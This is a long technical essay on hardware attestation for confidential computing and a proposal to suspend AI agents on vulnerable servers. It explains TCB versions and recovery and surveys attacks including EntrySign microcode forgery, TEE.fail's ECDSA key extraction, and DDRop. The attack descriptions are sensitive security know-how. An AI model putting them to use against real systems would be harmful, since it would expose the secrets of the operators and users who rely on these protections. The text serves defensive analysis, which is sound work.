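The server hasn't changed and presents the same certificate as before, but its microcode number, 12, is now below the 13 that level 1 requires. The verifier moves on to level 2, whose requirements all four numbers meet, and the status falls to OutOfDate. Under the proposal, the server's agents would have to stop.

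The BIOS component is one version newer than necessary, but that doesn't make up for the old microcode. If the administrator raised only the late microcode to 13, the early microcode would still be 12 and the server would still match level 2. A server that only just met the old list's third level would now match no level and become unsupported.

The server had the flaw before the new list existed. Its status therefore depends on what Intel knew and chose to enforce when it signed the list, so a verifier that keeps using the old list would continue to accept the server.

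### AMD's four TCB versions

AMD puts its version numbers in the attestation report itself. It combines them into the TCB version, a 64-bit number in which each byte holds the version of one component, such as the microcode or the SNP firmware. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) gives one byte layout for Turin, the Zen 5 server processors, and another for the older Genoa and Milan. A verifier that used the wrong layout would read one component's version as another's.

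A report contains four of these TCB versions:

| TCB version | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Current | The components running now |
| Committed | The oldest versions to which the host can still return |
| Launch | The components that were running when the guest started |
| Reported | The versions on which the report's signing key depends |

The first two differ because a cloud provider may want to try new firmware before making it permanent. Suppose the provider updates the SNP firmware from version 4 to version 5. The current version becomes 5, but the committed version stays at 4, so the provider can still go back. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes the command that makes the new firmware permanent. The command prevents a return to the earlier firmware and raises the reported version to match the installed one.

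The host can also set the reported version with a separate command. Even a malicious host cannot use this command to make its machine look newer than it is, because the reported version cannot exceed the committed one, which cannot exceed the current one. The host can make the machine look older, but this gains it nothing from a verifier. A provider might report an older version while updating thousands of servers, so that they all report the same version until the update is complete.

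A verifier should set a minimum for the reported version, because the signature depends on that version. Checking the committed version is also useful, because if only the current version contains a fix, the host could remove the fix after passing the check.

The verifier has to compare TCB versions byte by byte. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft standard for describing acceptable AMD machines, warns that ordering them like words in a dictionary, where the first difference decides, makes downgrade attacks possible. Suppose a policy requires microcode 80 and SNP firmware 5, and the microcode occupies the higher of two bytes. The required minimum is 80 × 256 + 5 = 20,485. A machine with microcode 81 and SNP firmware 4 has the value 81 × 256 + 4 = 20,740, so it passes if the verifier compares the totals, even though its SNP firmware is too old. On an EPYC 9005 server, SNP firmware 4 would leave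 the guest vulnerable to Fabricked.

AMD states the minimum versions for individual flaws in its security bulletins, as it did for StackWarp and Fabricked. Whoever maintains the verifier has to copy these versions into its policy, which is more work than downloading Intel's list. If they miss a bulletin, the policy will lack its minimum versions, and no status value will show the omission.

### Keys that depend on the version

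In AMD's first two versions of SEV, the security processor reported its own version number. An attacker who used a flaw to control old firmware could make it report a higher number. Enclaive's *TCB Versioning* explains that SEV-SNP gives the version check cryptographic strength. SEV-SNP derives the signing key from both a secret in the chip and the TCB version. AMD issues a certificate for each resulting key and has published a specification for software that retrieves these certificates.

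A hash chain shows how such a key can work. A hash function is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Suppose that versions run from 0 to 255 and that the chip contains a root secret which no update can read. The key material for version *v* is the result of hashing the root secret 255 − *v* times:

- For version 13, the chip hashes the secret 242 times.
- For version 12, it hashes the secret 243 times.

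Before new microcode or firmware starts, an unchangeable part of the chip reads the version from the signed update and passes on only the key material for that version. A machine on version 13 can hash its key material once more to get the material for version 12, but a machine on version 12 cannot reverse the hash to get the material for version 13. If there are several components, the chip can use a separate hash chain for each. This model is simplified, and vendors' constructions differ in detail.

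Intel's provisioning certification key also depends on the version. *SGX TCB Recovery* (Anati, 2016), slides from an Intel talk, describes a system that starts with a provisioning key embedded in every processor. Intel's servers hold matching root keys and use them to calculate the public half of each machine's key for every TCB level.

An unpatched machine therefore cannot pass as a patched one by presenting a different certificate. The certificate for the higher level contains a public key, and the machine cannot produce the matching private key. Changing a number in the certificate would invalidate Intel's signature.

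The same arrangement limits the damage from a stolen key. If an attacker uses a flaw in version 12 to copy a machine's key, they can sign false reports for version 12 from any computer, but not for version 13. Once verifiers refuse version 12, the key is useless. *SGX.fail* concludes that Intel can "in principle" recover SGX this way after every successful hardware attack. The recovery would fail if the attacker obtained the root secret, or could make the chip accept altered microcode as a newer version. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues, like many designers of attestation systems, assume that a TEE cannot sign false TCB information.

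### Sealed data after an update

As with the update against SgxPectre, an enclave on patched microcode can still open the files it sealed earlier. The update doesn't re-encrypt those files, so the enclave has to save them again under the new key. Anyone who stole the old key can continue to read files the enclave hasn't re-encrypted, as well as old copies of those it has. If such a file contains an agent's passwords, only changing them will stop the thief from using them.

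If the operator goes back to the old microcode, the enclave cannot decrypt anything it saved after the update. An agent could then lose its stored memory or credentials. An operator should therefore confirm that an update works before letting agents re-encrypt their data.

On AMD machines, a guest can ask the security processor for a key and choose whether that key depends on the TCB version. Leaving the version out is convenient because the key stays the same through updates and rollbacks, but a host that returned to vulnerable firmware could then obtain the same key again. The guest's builder makes this choice, and an agent's owner who relies on suspension should include the version.

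### TCB recovery step by step

TCB recovery is how Intel turns a fix into a changed attestation status. It involves the server's manufacturer, its operator, the verifier and the relying party:

1. Intel releases the repaired components with higher SVNs. Server manufacturers build some of them into a new BIOS, and others reach the machine through the operating system or hypervisor.
2. Intel issues new certificates and a new signed list, commonly on the day it discloses the flaw.
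3. The operator installs the update and obtains a certificate for the new TCB level. A server with several processors may first have to send Intel an updated description of itself, called a platform manifest. Otherwise Intel's service may have no certificate for the new level, and a fully patched server cannot prove that it is patched.
4. Verifiers begin to use the new list. Those that request the "early" list get it immediately. The rest get it when it becomes the "standard" list, commonly 12 months after disclosure.
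5. The relying party decides what to do about machines that are now out of date.

The delay in step 4 is deliberate. Intel explains that if the status changed immediately, a service could lose a large share of its users because their machines had not yet received the update. The standard list is the default, so an organisation that wants to suspend agents promptly has to request the early one.

If a second recovery begins within a year of the first, the early list reflects the second, while the standard list still predates both. Intel numbers its recoveries so that a verifier can request the list that includes the first recovery but not the second. An operator might want that list if the first fix is available for its servers but the second isn't yet.

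### Whether the version can change without a restart

Some fixes take effect in attestation while the machine keeps running, depending on the component. Intel lists what each kind of fix requires:

| Fix | What has to happen before attestation shows it |
|---|---|
| Microcode for SGX, loaded by the operating system | The operator closes all enclaves, the system updates the SVN, and the enclaves start again |
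| Microcode for TDX, loaded by the operating system | Nothing more, if the hypervisor supports updates that preserve running guests; otherwise a restart |
| New TDX module | The same as for TDX microcode |
| Microcode that only the BIOS can load | A new BIOS |
| Authenticated code module, a signed program in the BIOS | A new BIOS and a cold restart, with the power off |

An agent in an enclave therefore has to stop even for the mildest microcode update. An agent in a TDX guest may be able to continue if the provider's hypervisor supports it. If the operating system cannot update the SVN for SGX at runtime, a restart has the same effect, provided the system loads the microcode before starting the first enclave.

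In the two recoveries of August 2025 and February 2026, Intel lists six groups of flaws that affect its Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, code-named Granite Rapids. Three groups required a new TDX module, and the other three required new microcode. The operating system could load the microcode for one of those three, but the other two needed a new BIOS.

The attested version can also lag behind the microcode that is running. An SGX machine loads new microcode before the system updates the SVN, so a check between those two steps would classify the machine as out of date. This error doesn't endanger the agent's secrets, but it could cause an unnecessary suspension.

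On AMD servers, the current version can drop again on the same machine until the provider commits the new firmware. One successful check therefore doesn't prove the machine's later state, so the proposal depends on repeating the check.

### How fresh the answer is

The random number in the challenge rules out a replayed report, but the list of TCB levels can be old too.

Each of Intel's lists contains its date of issue and the date by which Intel will issue the next. In the sample, these are 13 April and 13 May 2022. A verifier that stores the list until the second date could miss a change for a month, even if it uses the early list. If it checks its machines once a day and renews its list every 30 days, a machine that becomes out of date just after a renewal could pass for up to 31 days. Downloading the list before every check would reduce this to about one day.

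The list may also reach the verifier through the operator of the machine being checked. Intel signs the list, so the operator cannot alter it, but could supply an older one. The recovery number rises with each recovery, so a verifier can protect against this by refusing any list with a number lower than the highest it has seen.

### What the report leaves out

The status SWHardeningNeeded doesn't show whether the developer hardened the enclave's code against Load Value Injection and similar flaws, so the verifier has to recognise the measurement of a hardened build.

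A company that compiled the agent's software itself can easily recognise a build, because it can calculate the measurement in advance. A customer of someone else's agent has to compile the published source code and obtain exactly the same measurement. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 applications for SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP and could reproduce the measurements of only ten. Three of those ten needed information that the developers had not published.

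In 88 of the 115 cases, the developers had not published both the source code and a reference measurement or release to compare with. Ten of the other 27 (37%) were reproducible. The 91% failure rate therefore mainly reflects unpublished material, but a customer cannot confirm the hardening whether the material is missing or the build fails to reproduce. Only one of the 12 SGX developers whom the researchers interviewed called reproducibility a priority.

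Platforms also differ in what they measure. SGX and SEV-SNP provide a single measurement of the initial contents. TDX provides five measurements, and software can extend four of them while the guest runs. The guest can use those four to record programs it loads later, if its software is set up to do so.

Firmware settings are only partly visible. Intel's attestation can return ConfigurationNeeded because hyper-threading is on, the integrated graphics unit is enabled or the voltage controls are unlocked. The status doesn't specify which, so the verifier has to look up the advisories attached to the TCB level. Settings that Intel hasn't connected to a status don't affect the result.

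Starting with recovery 18, disclosed in November 2024, Intel's verification library could omit advisories about the TDX module. The status and date were still correct, so a policy that rejected every outdated machine was unaffected. But a policy that accepted outdated machines unless a particular advisory appeared could have accepted a machine it should have rejected. Intel released a corrected library in late 2025.

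When Intel stops servicing a processor, it adds an identifier to its list at the next recovery, either INTEL-DOC-10000 for the end of regular updates or INTEL-DOC-10001 for the end of the servicing lifetime. Intel may no longer evaluate such processors for new flaws, so a cautious policy would treat the second identifier as a reason to move agents elsewhere, whatever the status.

Finally, a report describes the machine at one moment. A report from today won't show whether the server ran vulnerable microcode last week, or whether anyone copied an agent's passwords then. AMD's launch version helps a little, because if it is lower than the current version, the guest started on older components and has been running since before the update. A guest that has held secrets since then may have been compromised, even though the machine now passes.

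### What Nvidia's GPUs report instead

A GPU has its own firmware and its own attestation. An Nvidia GPU measures its firmware and configuration, then signs these measurements and the verifier's random number with a key unique to the chip. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and of the firmware that starts the GPU. It has no field for the CPU's microcode and doesn't use a list of TCB levels like Intel's.

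Nvidia publishes signed reference values for its driver and firmware releases. The verifier looks up the values for the reported versions, compares them with the measurements and checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. The measurements are hashes, so the verifier can only check them for an exact match and can't use them to tell which version is newer. To exclude vulnerable firmware, it needs a separate rule about which releases it accepts.

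The GPU and the confidential virtual machine also need a protected connection. According to the Trusted Computing Group, new accelerators support the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standard, which allows encrypted transport that ends inside the virtual machine, out of reach of the host's operating system. But the virtual machine holds the connection's keys in its own memory. If a CPU flaw lets the host read this memory, the host can decrypt what the agent sends to its model, and the GPU's report will still be valid.

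## When the attestation report is false

A verifier that requires the right minimum versions will still accept a vulnerable machine if the report it checks is false. SGAxe forged reports with a stolen attestation key, and Fabricked made AMD's security processor sign a false measurement, but vendors could fix the flaws behind both. Some other attacks are harder to prevent, particularly those that tamper with the machine's memory.

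### Forged microcode on AMD processors

In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD they could get around the signature check on its microcode updates. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4*, AMD fixed the flaw on 17 December, and the two companies disclosed it on 3 February 2025 as CVE-2024-56161. The flaw and a related one are together called EntrySign. Ubuntu lists processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected.

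AMD chose the wrong hash function. The processor identifies AMD's public key by its hash, and it also hashes the microcode to check the signature. AMD used AES-CMAC, a message authentication code, for both. Such a code lets two parties who share a secret key detect changes to their messages, but it does not protect against someone who knows the key.

CMAC splits a message into 16-byte blocks M₁, M₂ and so on. It combines each block with the previous result and encrypts the combination under the key K:

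Cᵢ = AES_K(Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Mᵢ)

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which combines two strings bit by bit. CMAC treats the last block slightly differently, but this doesn't affect the argument. Anyone who knows K can decrypt as well as encrypt, and can therefore run the calculation backwards. They fix the result they want and all of the message except one block, then solve for that block:

Mᵢ = AES_K⁻¹(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

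Anyone who knows the CMAC key can find a second message with the same 128-bit output in one short calculation, whereas a sound hash function of that length would require about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

AMD's processors shared a key, so anyone who learned it from one chip could attack the others. The key was also public. TechSpot reports that since Zen 1, AMD had used an example key from a document by NIST, the US standards institute. Bryant, writing for AMD's competitor Intel, adds that AMD used the key up to Zen 4, and that the researchers could forge new public keys with the same hash as AMD's. The processor would then accept microcode signed with the forger's own key.

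The attacker needs administrator rights on the host, but a TEE is supposed to protect against attackers who have them. Forged microcode can change what instructions do, including those a confidential virtual machine executes. It also makes the reported microcode version unreliable, because the processor core that supplies the version would be running the attacker's code. Making the signing key depend on the version doesn't solve this by itself, because a forged update could presumably carry any version number.

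AMD's repair had to cover both the signature check and the report. SecurityWeek's *AMD Patches CPU Vulnerability That Could Break Confidential Computing Protections* reports that the faulty check is in the processor's read-only memory, so the repair has to load at every start, before an attacker can load anything else. Owners therefore need a new BIOS. AMD also updated the SEV firmware, which runs on the separate security processor. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* explains that this firmware lets attestation reports show which machines have the update but doesn't fix the signature check.

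A verifier can use the SEV firmware version to identify machines patched against EntrySign, because forged microcode on the main cores doesn't control that firmware. A policy that checks only the microcode version could accept a machine running forged microcode. If the policy also requires the new SEV firmware, suspending agents on machines that fail the check is a sound response to EntrySign.

### What server memory encryption leaves out

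Attackers with physical access can interfere with memory directly. The processor encrypts a protected guest's data before sending it to the memory modules, but the encryption on current servers has two weaknesses.

One weakness of the memory encryption is that it is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. This makes the ciphertext side channels on AMD's processors possible. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, calls it a major root cause of two recent physical attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. AMD's newest server processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from someone who has attached equipment to the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory.

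The encryption also lacks freshness, so the processor cannot check whether the data it reads is the latest version. Suppose a guest lowers an AI agent's spending limit from $5,000 to $50. An attacker can restore the old ciphertext at the same address without knowing the key. It then decrypts without error, and the limit is $5,000 again.

Attacks on the memory bus were once considered expensive. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded the memory addresses an enclave used, which the processor doesn't encrypt. Earlier work put the cost of a setup for intercepting memory traffic at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues consider that figure vastly overestimated, and each of the attacks below cost at most about $1,000.

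### BadRAM and Battering RAM

Each memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the computer. BadRAM, disclosed in 2024, changes this information so that the module appears larger than it is. Several addresses then lead to the same memory cell.

Suppose an 8-gigabyte memory module reports its size as 16 gigabytes. The addresses at 1 gigabyte and 9 gigabytes then refer to the same cell. The processor blocks the hypervisor from the first address because it belongs to a protected guest, but not from the second, so the hypervisor can overwrite the guest's data through it. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* quotes the researchers as saying that with less than $10 of equipment they could fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into any virtual machine protected by SEV.

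Vendors could counter BadRAM by checking for such duplicate addresses when the machine starts. Battering RAM, which researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published in 2025, evades this check because its interposer creates duplicate addresses only after start-up. KU Leuven puts the cost at less than 50 euros. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, the attack could read and write the memory of SGX enclaves and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. It works only on servers with DDR4, the older type of memory.

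### WireTap and TEE.fail

WireTap and TEE.fail passively observe the memory bus. They exploit deterministic encryption by building a dictionary of ciphertexts and their corresponding values.

WireTap, disclosed on 30 September 2025, attacked SGX on servers with DDR4. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the interposer cost less than $1,000 and that the researchers extracted the attestation key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says the attack took under 45 minutes. It also says the researchers used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network and received the secret that network relies on.

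TEE.fail followed four weeks later and extended the method to DDR5 and TDX. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX, but the equipment could observe only one channel, or half a module. Chuang and colleagues therefore worked out how addresses map to modules and changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on the observed channel. They also kept emptying the processor's caches to make it fetch the data from memory, and controlled the enclave's execution so they could record at the right moment.

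They targeted the signing of an attestation report. Many signature programs draw a secret random number *k* for each signature and process it a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to pick a value from a table. Suppose a program handles four bits at a time, so the table has 16 entries. The attacker records the ciphertext of each entry as the program fills the table. When the program later uses an entry, its ciphertext matches one of the recorded ciphertexts. If it matches entry 11, the four bits are 1011. After 64 matches, the attacker knows all 256 bits of *k*.

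This is enough to calculate the private key. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, a signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r* · *d*) mod *n*

Here *h* is the hash of the signed message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Everyone can know *r*, *s*, *h* and *n*, so an attacker who also knows *k* can rearrange the formula:

*d* = (*s* · *k* − *h*) · *r*⁻¹ mod *n*

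Chuang and colleagues needed only one signing operation to extract Intel's provisioning certification key from machines that Intel's service rated UpToDate. Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on this key. They used it to certify their own attestation keys, then signed whatever reports they liked with those keys.

According to the Ritual engineer, the attack takes about 15 minutes. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes an account that puts it at three minutes. Either would be short enough for a maintenance visit.

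TCB recovery doesn't help against TEE.fail. Normally, a key stolen from a machine with old microcode becomes useless once verifiers require a newer version. But the attack works on fully updated machines, so an attacker could install the next update and steal the next key. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update.

Protecting the attestation key would not be enough either. Chuang and colleagues also extracted the private key of a Secret Network enclave without using Intel's keys, and this gave them the network's master key. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's code was written to keep secrets from affecting its timing, but the attackers could see the ciphertext of the values.

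### Nvidia's report from another computer

TEE.fail also undermines GPU attestation, even though Chuang and colleagues did not break Nvidia's keys. They attacked two applications built on dstack, Phala Network's software for running programs in TDX. One hosted Jupyter notebooks, which researchers use to run code interactively, and the other was a user interface for a language model.

A customer of such an application expects one report from Intel's hardware about the virtual machine and another from Nvidia's about the GPU. The researchers forged the Intel report and used a genuine Nvidia report from a GPU in a different computer. Both passed, and the applications ran without any TEE protection.

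The GPU's report could not reveal this because it depends on the virtual machine to show which GPU is in use. If the virtual machine is fake, a valid GPU report proves only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere. An AI agent's operator could therefore receive two valid reports while the owner of the machine reads the agent's prompts and passwords.

### DDRop

DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, exploits the lack of freshness protection on servers with DDR5. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts costing $159, excluding labour. The interposer runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier equipment for attacking DDR5 had to slow the memory down, which made an attack easier to notice. The researchers have published the designs.

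The interposer blocks chosen writes by introducing an error into the write command, which causes the memory module to discard it. It also suppresses the alert that would normally reach the processor. The old data stays in place.

On Intel TDX, the researchers used this against the page tables that the TDX module maintains for each guest. The module first fills each new page table with empty entries. DDRop drops these writes, so the table keeps data that the attacker left there earlier. The method worked every time, giving the attacker's own virtual machine access to any physical address.

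The researchers switched a victim's virtual machine into debugging mode, copied its memory and restored the original setting, without changing the victim's attestation status. They also started a malicious virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with the measurement of a legitimate one. The TDX module then signed a report containing the false measurement. As with Fabricked, revoking stolen keys would not help.

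SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on SEV-SNP as more limited. The table compares the five attacks.

| Attack | Equipment | Platforms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Under $10 | SEV-SNP | Faked attestation reports and backdoors in guests |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Access to enclave memory, false attestation on SEV-SNP |
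| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | SGX, with DDR4 | Stolen attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Forged SGX and TDX reports, keys from guests on all three |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Forged launch measurement and access to guests on TDX |

### The vendors' reply

Like Intel, AMD considers physical attacks out of scope, and both vendors repeated this position for DDRop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations for TEE.fail, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces none for duplicate addresses. Intel recommends protecting machines physically. SecurityWeek reports that Intel also pointed to a memory encryption feature on some Xeons as additional protection against Battering RAM.

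A vendor can still choose to fix a flaw outside its threat model. AMD did so for a physical attack that could run an attacker's code on the security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 and a bit in the platform information that shows whether they are present. A verifier can check this bit just as it checks a version number. AMD could fix the flaw because it was in firmware, whereas deterministic encryption is built into the processor.

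How much the exclusion matters depends on who has the machine. The exclusion is fairly reasonable in a large cloud provider's data centre. The Ritual engineer describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and says that Amazon and Microsoft run comparable sites. A stranger could not easily get in to attach an interposer, and an attack by staff would probably involve several people and leave traces.

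But the customer then has to trust the provider's guards and staff, which is weaker than being protected from the provider itself. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as ways around physical security. An attacker needs physical access to the server only once, because everything after the installation happens in software. Customers who have reason to fear their provider or its government should therefore not rely on a TEE alone.

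Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, calls removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model, since no security layer is unbreakable. The Ritual engineer quotes her statement. In her view, confidential computing is useful because it makes compelled disclosure of customers' data too expensive. This aim is more modest than the marketing claims, and the evidence on physical attacks supports her view.

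The exclusion removes almost all of the protection when strangers run the machines. Some blockchain networks let anyone contribute a server if it passes attestation. The server's owner has unlimited physical access and often a financial motive. BuilderNet, one of the systems that TEE.fail attacked, processes millions of dollars each month, and the attack costs less than $1,000. The WireTap paper therefore advises networks not to accept arbitrary parties as trusted nodes.

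Checking microcode doesn't make these machines safer, because the owner can install every update and still read the memory. An attacker planning a TEE.fail attack even has a reason to keep the machine updated, since a key from an up-to-date machine passes stricter policies. An agent that holds valuable secrets should not run on such a machine, whatever its attestation status.

Cloud customers can also be tricked into trusting a stranger's machine. Google publishes the firmware of its confidential virtual machines, and the Ritual engineer points out that anyone could run it on a machine in a basement. When the essay appeared, nothing in a TDX report from Google Cloud showed that the machine belonged to Google. If an attacker can redirect a customer's connection to their own machine, that machine may pass the check and the customer may then send it an agent's passwords.

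### A true report from the wrong machine

This kind of redirection can work even when the report is genuine. Customers usually connect to a TEE over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In attested TLS, the machine also ties an attestation report to the connection to show that the connection ends inside the attested TEE, much as SecretVM does with its Intel-signed token.

Suppose a company runs the same agent software on two servers. Server A is in a guarded data centre, and server B is somewhere an attacker can reach it. Both have the newest microcode and produce the same measurement. A customer tries to connect to A, but an attacker secretly redirects the connection to B. B's report is true and passes every check, yet the attacker can use an interposer to read the customer's secrets from B's memory. Researchers call this a diversion attack.

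Sakurai distinguishes this from a relay attack, in which the attacker places a computer between the customer and a genuine TEE. The attacker connects to the TEE, obtains a report and presents it to the customer over a separate connection. The customer believes that this second connection ends in the TEE, but the attacker can read everything sent over it. The random number in the challenge does not prevent this, because the report is fresh.

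SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none prevented relay attacks. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Contrast, made by the German company Edgeless Systems. One of the flaws, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity.

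Sakurai considers the danger narrower because, if the report includes the server's certificate, a relay attacker also needs a private key from inside the TEE. Sakurai assumes that such a key can leak only through a physical attack, reasoning that attestation would reveal known flaws in the TCB and that bugs in the protected program are a separate problem. This assumption is too optimistic for a policy about AI agents, because software attacks have extracted keys from TEEs before a fix was available, and a bug in the agent's own software could also expose the key.

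Standards work on the problem is under way. An Internet-Draft published through the IETF (2026) analyses schemes in which the report arrives while the two sides are still setting up the connection. Another approach sends the report after the encrypted connection is set up, which Sakurai expects to prevent relay attacks. With this approach alone, the customer still could not tell which of two identical servers had answered.

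An unpatched machine could present the report of a patched one. The verifier would then record a pass, and the agent would keep running on the vulnerable machine instead of being suspended. Verifiers should therefore check which processor produced each report, as well as the versions it lists.

### Proving where a machine stands

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all provide a unique identifier for each processor. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for this identifier. A verifier carries out the usual attestation, then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the certificate. If they match, the organisation has registered that machine.

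This protects against keys stolen from machines outside the organisation. A thief who takes a key from a server at home can sign false reports, but the vendor's certificate ties that key to the server's own identifier, for which the organisation has issued no certificate. Sakurai uses the processor's identifier rather than its attestation key because the key changes with every TCB update, and the organisation would have to register each machine again. The organisation can also revoke its own certificate for a machine when it sells the machine or suspects an attack, without waiting for the chip's vendor.

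The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on TDX and 5.5 on SGX, which is negligible for a check that runs a few times a day. But TEE Anchor is a prototype, and its designer, who works at the Japanese company Acompany, produced the evidence for it. The design explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines from its threat model, so a dishonest technician could still attach an interposer to a registered server.

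Other schemes differ mainly in who vouches for the machine. The table's descriptions largely follow Sakurai, who has a stake in the comparison.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that issues its own certificates | Customers must trust that organisation's physical security |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only SGX and TDX |
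| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | A cloud provider registered with AMD | Covers only SEV-SNP and is apparently not open to other organisations |
| Proof of Cloud | Several independent organisations | Registering a machine is slow and costly |

Proof of Cloud keeps a shared, signed registry that links processors to physical locations. Its members may visit a machine in person or attach radio tags that reveal tampering, and a majority must approve each new entry. This suits networks whose participants don't trust one another. A company that rents all its servers from one provider would gain little from a vote and could rely on the provider's certificate.

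Cloud providers don't always offer a signed statement that a machine runs in their cloud. In the Ritual engineer's comparison, Microsoft Azure signs one, but the hardware report measures Microsoft's own software layer rather than the customer's operating system. Google had no equivalent for ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines, though it was reportedly working on one. Amazon signs its Nitro attestations, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory and is not a hardware TEE in the same sense.

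All these schemes require the customer to trust the provider again, but only to keep intruders away from the hardware and to register its machines honestly. The TEE still protects against an administrator who has full control of the software but cannot enter the building. This division of trust is reasonable for most companies that run agents in a large cloud, and the verifier should require an endorsement wherever one is available.

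### Memory that detects old data

A lasting repair would change the memory encryption. The original SGX on personal computers varied the encryption with every write, so repeated data gave different ciphertexts and an attacker could not use a dictionary of known ciphertexts. Chuang and colleagues note that Intel gave up this protection on servers to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

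Memory size matters because the amount of data needed to provide freshness grows with it. One method is to keep a counter for each 64-byte line of memory, increase it at every write and include it in the encryption and in an integrity check. A terabyte contains about 17 billion lines, so at eight bytes per counter, the counters alone would take up about 128 gigabytes, an eighth of the memory.

The counters would be too large to store inside the processor, and an attacker could restore old counters in outside memory along with old data. The processor therefore has to protect them with a tree of further checks and keep only the top of the tree on the chip. If each node covers eight below it, a tree for 512 megabytes has eight levels and one for a terabyte has twelve. A memory access may have to pass through several levels, which slows it down. Real designs can reduce this delay but not eliminate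 it.

TDX has an optional mode called cryptographic integrity, which detects when someone has altered data using a different guest's key, but it protects only partly against DDRop. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, it would have stopped an attacker from using DDRop to switch another customer's guest into debugging mode. It would not have stopped an attacker from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine, because the stale data there is encrypted under the right key.

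Sakurai considers waiting for new hardware unrealistic as of 2026, and servers already in use will keep their current memory encryption until their owners replace them. For those servers, the most practical addition to a version check is a list of approved processors in guarded buildings.

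## How long vulnerable machines stay trusted

Even a genuine report from a guarded data centre is of little use if the verifier's policy still accepts the vulnerable version. The proposal to suspend agents assumes that verifiers change their policy promptly once a flaw is known. The best evidence on whether they do comes from *SGX.Fail*, which measured how long fixes took to reach machines and examined two commercial products that relied on SGX. Both products gave secrets to vulnerable machines after the flaws had become public.

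### From discovery to enforcement

Several parties have to act before a newly found flaw leads a verifier to reject a machine:

1. Researchers report the flaw to the vendor and keep it secret while the vendor prepares a fix. This embargo lasted 247 days for ÆPIC Leak, from 5 December 2021 to 9 August 2022.
2. The flaw becomes public, and anyone with the necessary skill can try to exploit it.
3. The vendor releases new microcode, ideally by the same day. For CacheOut, this took more than four months.
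4. The machine's maker builds the microcode into a new BIOS, which the operator has to install.
5. The vendor issues a new TCB list that marks unpatched machines as out of date.
6. The verifier starts using the new list, often after a grace period that gives operators time to update.
7. The verifier checks the machine again.

These stages can overlap, and the fifth doesn't always happen. According to Swidowski and colleagues, whether Intel begins a TCB recovery depends on the severity of the flaw and other factors. Without a recovery, a machine that lacks the fix keeps its old status.

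### How long firmware updates took

Van Schaik and colleagues measured the fourth stage. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers (ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI) and searched the files for microcode, because the manufacturers' descriptions were unreliable. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, of which roughly 5,300 were the first on a particular product to fix one of six SGX flaws disclosed between 2018 and 2020.

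The median delay between public disclosure and a fix ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo, and the median manufacturer took 52 days. Some products had the fix before the flaw became public, while others waited many months. The true delays were probably longer, because the figures include only products that eventually received a fix. The figures also depend on the accuracy of the upload dates on the manufacturers' websites.

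A BIOS update is slow to produce because the manufacturer has to test it on each product, since a faulty update can leave a machine unable to start. Software makers are much faster. Van Schaik and colleagues cite earlier research which found that 78.8% of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities had a fix by the day of disclosure.

The researchers give exact delays for each flaw only for the updates that Microsoft distributed through Windows:

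| Flaw | Disclosure | Microsoft's update | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative Store Bypass, a relative of Spectre | 21 May 2018 | 10 July 2018 | 50 days |
| Foreshadow | 14 August 2018 | 21 August 2018 | 7 days |
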